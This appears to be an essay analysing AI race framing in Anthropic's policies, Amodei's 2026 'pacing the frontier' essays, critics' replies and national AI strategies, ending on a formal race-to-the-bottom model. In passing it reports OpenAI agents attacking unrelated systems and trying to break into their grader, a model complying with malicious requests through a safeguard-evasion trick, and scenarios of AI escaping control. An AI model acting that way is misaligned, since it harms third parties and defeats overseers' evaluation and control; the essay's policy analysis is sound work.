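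None of these is a close race against careless rivals, which was Anthropic's stated reason for changing the policy. In April the company partly filled this gap by adding a sentence. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that sentence states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification, and the sentence gives no criteria for deciding whether to pause.

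The change is smaller than it looks, because the old promise already had an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". A later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax, and now starts from weaker ones that it may strengthen. They were critical at first but came to prefer the new policy on balance, because they think a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place promises it would not honour. A promise to pause at a threshold also gives a company a reason to deny having reached it.

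Under the first rule in the appendix, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead. This gives the company a safety reason to want a longer lead.

### Two scenarios for 2028

In a statement on an earlier AI summit in Paris, Anthropic had already listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects that deserved more urgency. In *2028* (May 2026), the company wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the most capable models if they acted now.

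Anthropic's argument rests on computing power. An analysis it cites forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly do this research themselves, so a lead in chips becomes a lasting lead in AI. It says China is close behind because of smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation of American models. This partly answers Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that leads in AI last. If followers depend on those channels, a government can slow them by closing them.

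In the first scenario, Washington tightens export controls, blocks distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Democracies set the world's rules for AI, and China has more reason to cooperate. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI faster than America does, and much of the world relies on cheap Chinese systems.

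The second scenario is milder than its introduction suggests. The introduction describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they stay a few months behind. That is close to the present gap, since Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months". The harm in the scenario comes mostly from China making better use of slightly weaker models. Yet Anthropic ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition, and two of its three groups of policies concern access to chips and models. In a reply to the paper, The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, argued that cheap and "good enough" Chinese AI is the real threat, a view that the second scenario gives some support.

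Anthropic is wary of the word "race", which it thinks "can give the false impression that there is a finish line", and prefers to describe a continuing contest. This removes the finish line from race framing but keeps the idea that one side's lead is the other's loss.

### Why there are two scenarios instead of three

Anthropic's 2023 scenarios differed in how hard AI safety would turn out to be, which nobody can choose. Its 2028 scenarios, written in 2026, describe what would happen if Washington did or did not adopt a set of policies. These two scenarios present a choice but do not test it, because Anthropic decided how each one ends. CFG's researchers, by contrast, wrote their scenarios before choosing policies.

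Neither 2028 scenario includes a democratic lead that ends in loss of control, a stall in AI progress, or a laboratory or government abusing the American lead. The company does discuss safety in the paper, but as something that a close race weakens and that Chinese laboratories neglect.

| If safety is | America leads by 12 to 24 months | China is a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Anthropic's first scenario, much as written | Anthropic's second scenario, much as written |
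| Hard but possible | Depends on whether the leaders use the time for safety work | Companies skip tests, and governments hesitate to regulate |
| Impossible | An American system escapes control first | A system from either country escapes control |

Anthropic covers the top row and mentions the danger in the right-hand cell of the middle row. In 2023, it said it should assume it might be in the situation the bottom row describes.

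Officials who read only the May paper would learn that the outcome depends on whether America leads, but not that Anthropic had once considered it possible that nobody should build such systems. The company could answer that a paper about competition need not repeat everything in its safety policy, and it did write of a "safe" lead and of building one "responsibly".

### What a longer lead would buy

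The best safety argument for a lead is that it gives a country time to be careful. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments avoid rules that might slow them down. The company adds that having careful developers in the lead matters in itself. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

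A lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down, and slowing down shrinks the lead. Suppose American companies are 24 months ahead and use 18 of those months for safety work while China keeps going. They finish six months ahead, nearly back in the close race they wanted to avoid. In Anthropic's good scenario the lead keeps growing, so the leading companies are not using much of it to slow down.

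American laboratories also compete with one another. In the good scenario, a small number of them share the frontier. If they are a month apart, each still has a reason to hurry, even with China two years behind. Anthropic promises to delay only if no competitor of any nationality is close, or if all the close ones have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. A national lead therefore makes caution possible only if American companies slow down together, which the May paper doesn't propose.

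The prospect of a large lead could also provoke an attack. Anthropic calls an "overwhelming AI advantage" a deterrent to aggression, but in OpenAI's example of two nations, a country that expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage may prefer to attack first. Bauschard (2026) similarly writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look "like a closing window" to China. He cites a warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought AGI was near.

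Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, was answering Amodei's September essay, but his main objection also applies to the May paper. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". People who warn of it rarely specify which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Military drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as good models. He also notices that writers who fear AI may escape human control tend to assume that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government.

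His criticism is fair about military domination but less fair about repression. Anthropic cites China's surveillance in Xinjiang and its censorship, which are good evidence that the government would use better AI in the same way. They are weaker evidence for a lead over China as the remedy. In the company's good scenario, China gets the capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so that lead would delay automated repression inside China by a year or two without preventing it.

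### Slowing down without stopping

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had proved extremely good at finding flaws in software. By September he wanted much stronger measures. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models.

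Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

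He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

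The second step supplies what the May paper lacked, a way for American companies to spend their lead together.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to learn about advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he believes one or two more years of work could greatly reduce the danger.

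This is the best evidence that Anthropic's advice responds to events. The company was already looking out for both kinds of development in 2023, when it wrote that AI might speed up its own development and that researchers should watch for power-seeking and deception. But it had not said in advance what it would recommend if they appeared. In May, Anthropic also described AI helping to improve AI, and treated it as a reason to secure a lead quickly. Four months later, Amodei treated a stronger version of the same trend as a reason to slow down. The OpenAI incident can explain part of the difference, but faster progress alone does not determine whether a government should speed up or slow down.

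At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily and delay one large training run by six weeks.

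In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain, though he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
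| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He thought delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The measures are real but small compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that "it is possible to build AI safely". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The claim that AI can be built safely matters most, because it sets aside the pessimistic scenario, and in 2023 Anthropic wanted strong evidence before doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim without arguing for it. The AI Security Institute's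 November warning to Burnham is evidence against the claim.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. He expects it to need many years, far more than any American lead could provide, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then a serious attempt at a deal with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing, which is quite close to Amodei's first choice. Amodei's plan may be enough if safety work needs one more year, but only an international agreement could provide ten.

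### The four questions at each stage

| Document | What is unknown | Futures considered | Doubt about rivals and the value of a lead | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 plan | How hard safety will be, and whether progress will continue | Three, including one where control is impossible | Treats races as a danger | Evidence of which case is real |
| February 2026 policy | Whether models have crossed thresholds, and what competitors will do | Three, none with close and careless rivals | Calls careless rivals likely, not certain | A clear lead, or strong evidence of rivals' safeguards |
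| May 2026 paper | The exact size of the American lead | Two, both decided by American policy | Very little | No event named |
| September 2026 essay | How soon misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe | Unchecked progress, paced progress, and a Chinese lead if America slows too much | Little about the danger of a Chinese lead | Two developments, named after they happened |
| November 2026 essay | Where to draw the line on AI that improves itself | Unchecked progress, paced progress and a pause | Weighs fear of China against the need for safety | Ceasing to believe that safe AI is possible |

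The 2023 plan does best, and the May paper does worst. Taken alone, the May paper is fairly consistent because, like the White House's plan, it professes little uncertainty. But Anthropic had already published its doubts about safety, and in the May paper it recommended a lead over China without considering what that lead would be worth if those doubts proved right.

Loss of control is again a central concern in the essays, but the promise to stop depends on what the company believes, which outsiders cannot observe. To make the promise a signpost, Anthropic would have to say what test result or incident would end that belief.

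### Whether slowing down helps China

Some of Amodei's critics think his proposed slowdown would go too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning. Their worry is reasonable, because if China is only months behind and does not slow down, a long American delay would give it the lead.

Amodei limits his proposal for this reason. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he also wants an extra year or two for safety, and Anthropic estimates that the lead in May was at least several months. Unless the true lead is much longer than that, his limit allows less time than he wants for safety.

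The May paper could close the gap, because if export controls lengthened the lead to 12 or 24 months, American companies could use that time to slow down. The two documents form a more coherent strategy together than either does alone, but their timelines don't match. Amodei expected that a swarm could be capable of catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, by September 2027 at the latest, while the May paper places the longer lead in 2028. Evaluators could start work before then, and so could waiting periods and talks with China.

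In September Amodei complicated his proposal to coordinate with China by asking Washington, in the same essay, to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports the hostile response of China's commerce ministry. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, supports export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. The Toda Peace Institute objects to relying on a coalition of democracies at all, arguing that risks on the scale Amodei describes need a body with wider legitimacy. It suggests starting with a United Nations process on verification.

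Anthropic answered in May that China will engage most productively when America has a large advantage. That may be true of some negotiations, since a country far behind gains more from a deal that limits the leader. But the country behind could also conclude that the leader wants to make its weakness permanent. There is a little evidence that a large lead isn't needed first. In September 2026, while the American lead was still short, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Amodei welcomed their steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on development.

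### "Race to the top", and who should set the pace

Anthropic says it competes at the frontier because a leading company can improve how the others behave, an approach it calls a "race to the top". Amodei insists that this means showing that careful practices are possible and giving competitors a reason to copy them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

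Some evidence supports him. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies. Nobody knows how many of these rules would exist if Anthropic had stayed small or never been founded. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

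Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is leading its competitors in two races, towards better safety practices and towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are inadequate, and he points out that by Amodei's own account a company can influence others from second place. If so, the need for influence is a better reason to stay near the frontier than to lead.

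Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting a competitor limit how fast AI is developed. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and that each of his proposals would benefit the company. Karpf especially doubts that evaluators who work inside a laboratory would be effective. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and they can impose fines, whereas an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the laboratory's employees earn will eventually apply for a job at the laboratory. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

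Amodei answers part of this in the November essay. He wants to make evaluators compulsory and let the government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. He would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those rules could cost Anthropic a great deal, so self-interest is a poor explanation for them, though it is still a good reason for someone else to choose the evaluators and set the length of the waiting period.

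Anthropic also lost some trust over the February change. Williams and Freund write that the company let many people believe its promise to pause was binding, despite the escape clause, and did not correct them. They largely accept its reasons for the change, but think regaining trust will depend on whether it follows through on the new policy.

Better documents alone cannot restore that trust. Anthropic would do much more to restore it by keeping to a delay that set it back while its competitors carried on. Its 14-day wait and six-week postponement are delays of this kind, but by Lifland's estimates it would lose very little time to them.

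## How race recommendations enter uncertain documents

Most of these writers admit somewhere that they do not know how AI will develop, but they differ in how much they let that affect their advice.

| Document | What the authors call unknown | Futures considered | Doubt about the rival and the lead | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House plan, 2025 | Why models behave as they do, and how much AI will change work | One, with a race | Almost none | Regular comparisons of AI adoption |
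| Clifford's plan for Britain, 2025 | How far AI will advance | Slow and fast progress, but no loss of control | Britain needs a stake, not a win | Nothing named |
| CFG, 2026 | AI's whole trajectory | Five, including a plateau and a loss of control | Rivals' aims vary, but a stronger Europe always counts as good | Nothing named |
| RAND's race model, 2025 | Whether AGI will emerge, and how each side values it | A race every time, with loss of control as part of a shared cost | Listed among the limitations | Different values for the prize, the odds or the cost |
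| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The date | Two endings, both after a race | China always races | Gives no advice |
| Segal, 2026 | When new capabilities will emerge | Several mentioned, none used to test the advice | Little | Nothing named |
| Stokes, 2026 | How close China is to AGI, and whether strikes would work | Four ways the balance could shift | Doubts the size of the American lead | Intelligence that agencies have yet to specify |
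| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Very little | Continued progress | Almost none | Nothing named |
| OpenAI's security paper, 2026 | Whether computing decides national power | Gradual, abrupt and uneven change, but no loss of control | Questions the value of a lead in computing | Research, with no particular result named |
| Anthropic's plan, 2023 | How hard safety will be | Three, including one where control is impossible | Treats races as a danger | Evidence of which case is real |
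| Anthropic's paper, May 2026 | The exact size of the American lead | Two, both decided by American policy | Very little | Nothing named |

Nearly all of these authors answer the first consistency question well but the other three less well. Only Anthropic in 2023 and RAND's modellers state clearly what would reverse their advice, and neither recommends racing. The authors who most want a lead also express the least doubt about the rival. Eleven hand-picked documents can't show how common these patterns are, but other researchers' studies of dozens of strategies have found some of them too.

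### Doubt about AI, confidence about the rival

The White House and Segal express some doubt about AI but very little about China. Stokes does better because he treats China's progress as something American agencies still have to find out. CFG does too, because it includes one future in which talk of an arms race fades.

The two beliefs may have different sources. People who study AI keep seeing evidence that it is unpredictable, but they may take their view of China from general foreign policy debate. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives this idea some support. In a survey of 2,000 people, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no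 more or less worried about China. RAND infers that this worry reflects people's views of China rather than fears about AI. Strategists are not typical members of the public, but if their worry about China is also separate from their views on AI, they could become much less certain about AI without changing their minds about China.

### Many futures reduced to two

Clifford compares slow progress with fast progress, *AI 2027* has two endings, and Anthropic's May paper compares a future in which Washington acts with one in which it does not. Authors presumably like pairs because readers can easily compare them, but just three yes-or-no uncertainties (whether the rival is racing, whether a lead lasts and whether people can control AI) give eight possible futures. Anthropic essentially compared two policies within one of the eight, in which China is racing, a lead lasts and people can control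 AI. CFG and the British government's scientists avoided this by keeping five futures each.

Many governments use scenarios without applying them to their economic goals. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) studied national strategies from an OECD database. They report a sample of "15-20" strategies, but their table lists 20. Two coders recorded which of 12 objectives, eight foresight methods and ten policy instruments each strategy contained. They then scored the connection between each pair from 1, if both only appeared in the same strategy, to 3, if the strategy explained how one supported the other.

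Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95 per cent of the strategies, and 85 per cent explicitly connected it to research funding. Although 55 per cent used scenarios, these were only weakly connected to competitiveness. Governments explained how they would pay for competitiveness more often than they examined the futures in which it would help.

These findings are only suggestive. The paper is vague about its sample size, and it describes the connection between ethical goals and public participation in foresight as weak in one place and strong in another. A strategy also scores higher for making connections explicit, whether or not the assumptions behind them are right. Britain's strategies of 2018 and 2021 ranked among the four most coherent, but they could have done so even if their goals were wrong.

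### The cost of losing and the cost of winning unsafely

Anthropic's May paper describes a world shaped by Chinese AI but omits one in which America wins and then loses control of its own systems. Clifford's worst case for investing too much is wasted money. *AI 2027* does not overlook the danger of winning, since its race ending describes a victory that kills nearly everyone. RAND's modellers include the danger as a harm that both countries share, and Jackson subtracts accident damage when he decides who has won.

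The omission came despite warnings. CNAS, the think tank where Stokes works, argued in 2019 that the real danger for each country was not falling behind but "that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to rush". Authors may leave out this danger because readers can easily picture a hostile government using AI against them, but find it harder to picture a disaster that their own side causes while it is winning, or to say whom to blame for it.

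Countries with no prospect of winning the AI race show a similar imbalance. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (July 2026) examined how African governments discuss AI. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the Union's strategy and national strategies from 13 countries (12 according to their introduction). They rated each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific it was about implementation.

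| Attention to safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania |

All 13 countries strongly emphasized development. Where they discussed safety, they mostly meant immediate problems such as disinformation and data privacy. They paid little attention to concentrated power or the risks of increasingly capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan attribute this to a "catch-up imperative", the belief that a country must adopt AI quickly to escape its economic disadvantage. They quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who expressed this belief when he said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

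A poor country can reasonably put hospitals and electricity ahead of a distant danger. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this defence, but point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening. Audience also seems to matter. Of the nine countries they rated on both strategies and speeches, four gave safety less attention in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. OpenAI similarly expressed less doubt when asking the government for measures than its researchers did when writing about security.

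### What "leadership" means

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories and identified 95 with national AI strategies. They excluded strategies they could not obtain or read in English, which left 74 documents. They marked each goal, approach and principle as present or absent, so a passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter.

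| What the strategies contained | Number out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The countries behind 59 strategies cannot all come first, so most of their governments must mean something milder by leadership. Kenya wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, and Rwanda has a similar ambition. The low figure for national security suggests that many governments want to lead without having a military rival in mind, although Faveri and Bhasin note that some may cover security in separate strategies.

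The word can also make a weak argument look sound. An author might argue as follows:

1. Countries that use AI widely will prosper, so leadership in AI is valuable.
2. The country with the best models leads in AI.
3. So a country must build the best models before its rivals do.

Leadership means using AI well in the first step and having the best models in the second. Each step may be true under its own meaning of leadership, but the conclusion follows only if the meaning is the same in both.

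*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) finds that American officials measure AI leadership by computing power, market value and test results, while Chinese officials look at how deeply AI is built into public services and industry. Each country could be ahead by its own measure. CNAS (2021) compared AI to electricity and thought that countries might be racing to adopt it, which is different from an arms race.

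In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They found that governments switch between treating AI as a contest that only one side can win and as something from which everyone can gain. Governments also mix security, economic and status goals, and deliberately leave the meaning of AI open. They may do so because a loose definition lets trade and defence ministries support the same strategy, but it also makes it hard to check whether the strategy has worked.

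Jackson largely avoids the problem by naming five separate contests. David Sacks is also clear, because he defines winning as the world running on American technology, though other officials may not share his definition.

### Rankings that turn leadership into a number

Governments often use international rankings to see how they are doing. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reports that some have made a higher ranking a policy goal. A ranking gives every country a position, so it encourages officials to think of AI as a race even if they never asked whether it is one.

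Chatham House doubts that the rankings measure progress well. An index from the consultancy Oxford Insights weighted ten indicators equally, so having an AI strategy counted as much as the share of people using the internet. Seven of the ten came from other indexes. Some rankings count a large research university and a small start-up as one "AI player" each. Others use self-reported skills from LinkedIn, which is more popular in some countries than others, or citation counts, which can understate research from poorer countries.

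The choice of weights alone can decide who is ahead. In this invented example, two countries have scores out of 100 for the quality of their models and for how widely people use AI:

| | Models | Use | Equal weights | 40% models, 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Country B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63 |

Country A leads when the index weights its measures equally. If the index gives slightly more weight to use, Country B leads, though neither country has changed. Country A's government might then announce that it has fallen behind and must catch up.

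### Measures that are easy to adopt

CFG favoured politically tractable measures, which may help explain why none of its twenty measures would stop a company from building a more dangerous model. Stokes's military strikes and Amodei's proposed speed limit would both face strong opposition, so tractability does not explain them.

Faveri and Bhasin found a similar preference for easy measures across national strategies. Of the 74 strategies, 71 support research, but fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or focus on laws and regulation. Research spending creates few opponents, whereas a regulation usually burdens somebody who can object. Nearly all governments endorse ethical AI, but that commits them to very little if they do not say who will enforce it.

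Choosing feasible measures is often sensible, because a plan helps only if someone adopts it. But it is a mistake to treat feasibility as evidence that a measure works in many futures. Authors can avoid this by publishing the measures they rejected and their reasons, so readers can see whether they dropped a measure because it was likely to fail or because it was unpopular.

### Authors with a stake

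OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from some of the policies they recommend. Companies with executives on the 2021 commission might benefit too. A technology investor wrote Britain's plan. CFG and Segal have no comparable commercial interest, yet both recommend competitiveness. But CFG exists to advise Europeans, which may explain why it made "Europe's position" part of its test.

The claim that there is an AI race is particularly useful to companies that oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that American policymakers use this claim to limit rules at home and that it reduces international agreements to weak statements of principle. The article quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

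For CSET's *Mainframes*, analysts also tried to measure who uses the language of competition, and why. They searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019, and classified each use of the competition frame by whether it was meant to explain events, motivate change or criticise the frame itself. Most uses were meant to explain events. American uses that called for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

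In its larger study, CSET found 1,702 uses of the competition frame among 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, carried 509 of these, or about 30 per cent, which suggests that companies spread much of the language themselves. But the search also picked up companies boasting of beating their business rivals, which is not necessarily a call for a race with China.

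The competition frame was also less common than its reputation suggests. More than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four frames that CSET studied. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He found an innovation frame in 417, an ethics frame in 413 and a competition frame in only 187. All the messages predate ChatGPT, and politicians may have changed their language a great deal since.

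### Whether race language persuades people

The few experiments on race language give little sign that it makes readers favour racing. If it did, that could explain why authors use it.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment on race framing. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. One argued that America should stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and the third made the same warning with an appeal to common humanity. All participants were then asked whether they supported more spending on military AI and more cooperation with China.

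Neither the nationalist article nor the appeal to common humanity noticeably changed anyone's preferences. Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military spending by 27 per cent. Many people did not see military spending and cooperation as alternatives, since support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (the correlation was -0.05). Everyone had read about an arms race at the start, so the experiment could not show how people would have answered without reading about one.

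*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, either about competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information or only basic facts about the think tank. The stories raised engagement, which meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, by 30 per cent compared with the basic facts. Economic and geopolitical messages did no better than ethical ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to. The study measured attention, not support for a policy.

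A much smaller test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 members of an online group to estimate how likely the United States and China were to cooperate. Some, chosen at random, first imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough. The title suggests that the scenario made people expect more cooperation, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

None of these experiments compared race language with neutral language and then asked people which policies they wanted. A Change Research poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. This suggests that any effect of race language on the public has limits. Race language may still influence a small number of officials, or give them a convenient reason for something they already wanted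 to do.

### Error, interest or sound judgement

Three explanations, which lead to different predictions, could account for a recommendation to race in a document that professes deep uncertainty. Its authors may have reasoned badly, they may benefit from the recommendation, or they may have good reasons to believe in the race that they did not write down.

| | Error | Interest | Sound but unstated judgement |
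|---|---|---|---|
| Where doubt appears | In subjects the authors know well, whoever benefits | In research, but not in requests for money or rules | About AI, while the authors can produce evidence about the rival |
| Which measures they choose | A mixture, including some that do not benefit them | Mostly ones that benefit them | Ones that suit a race, even at a cost to themselves |
| If the rival turns out not to be racing | They keep the advice until someone points out the problem | They find a new reason for the same request | They change the advice |

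Some evidence does little to show whether a race recommendation comes from error, interest or sound judgement. Suppose a reader thinks all three equally likely, then notices that the authors name nothing that would change their advice. If, to use invented figures, this happens in 80 per cent of cases of error, 90 per cent of cases of interest and 70 per cent of cases of sound judgement, the chance of interest rises only from 33 to 38 per cent.

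A request that would cost its authors a lot of money is more informative. If such a request appears in 30 per cent of cases of error, 10 per cent of cases of self-interest and 50 per cent of cases of sound judgement, finding one raises the chance of sound judgement from 33 to 56 per cent and lowers the chance of self-interest from 33 to 11 per cent.

Segal has no obvious commercial stake, so he seems either to have made an error or to have left a judgement unstated. A sentence explaining why an American lead is worth having would help show which. CFG's case looks more like error, because CFG openly described a test that favoured European competitiveness and seems not to have noticed the effect. The White House may have secret intelligence about China, but it could protect that intelligence and still state how confident it is that China is racing, as intelligence agencies often do.

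Self-interest explains OpenAI's case fairly well, because its doubts did not appear in requests that would have benefited it. If the company still wants 100 gigawatts of new electricity a year but no longer mentions China, that would be further evidence. But OpenAI has also asked for mandatory rules, and different employees wrote the documents.

Self-interest and sincere belief can also work together. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. A company can hire people who already believe in the race and promote those who argue for it best, without asking anyone to say anything they think is false.

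Anthropic is harder to classify. In its May paper, it asked for export controls that would hurt its Chinese competitors, which either self-interest or sound judgement could explain. In November, Amodei proposed letting the government block his company's models, which self-interest doesn't explain well. But he could be sincere and willing to make large sacrifices, and still be wrong about the race.

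## Whether race framing displaces safety work

Race language may change few people's minds and still do harm if officials and executives who think in terms of a race put less effort into safety than they otherwise would. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence would divert time and money from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy. Their warning is about an actual race. The narrower claim about framing is that a government or company that describes its situation as a race will do less safety work than one that faces the same rivals and the same uncertainty about AI but describes its situation some other way.

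### Framing and competition

The effects of race framing are hard to separate from those of competition because the same event can cause both race talk and cuts to safety work. Suppose a minister learns that a Chinese laboratory has almost caught up, gives a speech about the AI race and shortens a testing programme from six months to two. The news might have led to the same cut even without the speech. A politician who already wanted fewer rules may also mention the race only to justify removing them.

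Race framing can also displace safety work by provoking a rival. If officials in Beijing read the speech and speed up AI development, as in the spiral that Arbel and Tokson describe, real competition grows, and later cuts to safety are partly an effect of the speech. A study that compared only countries facing equal competition would miss this effect.

The best evidence would therefore be a case where the language changed while the rivalry stayed the same, and safety work then changed too. Nobody has found a clean case, so any answer has to rely partly on theory.

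### A model of cutting corners

The best-known theory is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

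A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is large, a team gains little by skimping.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

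*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

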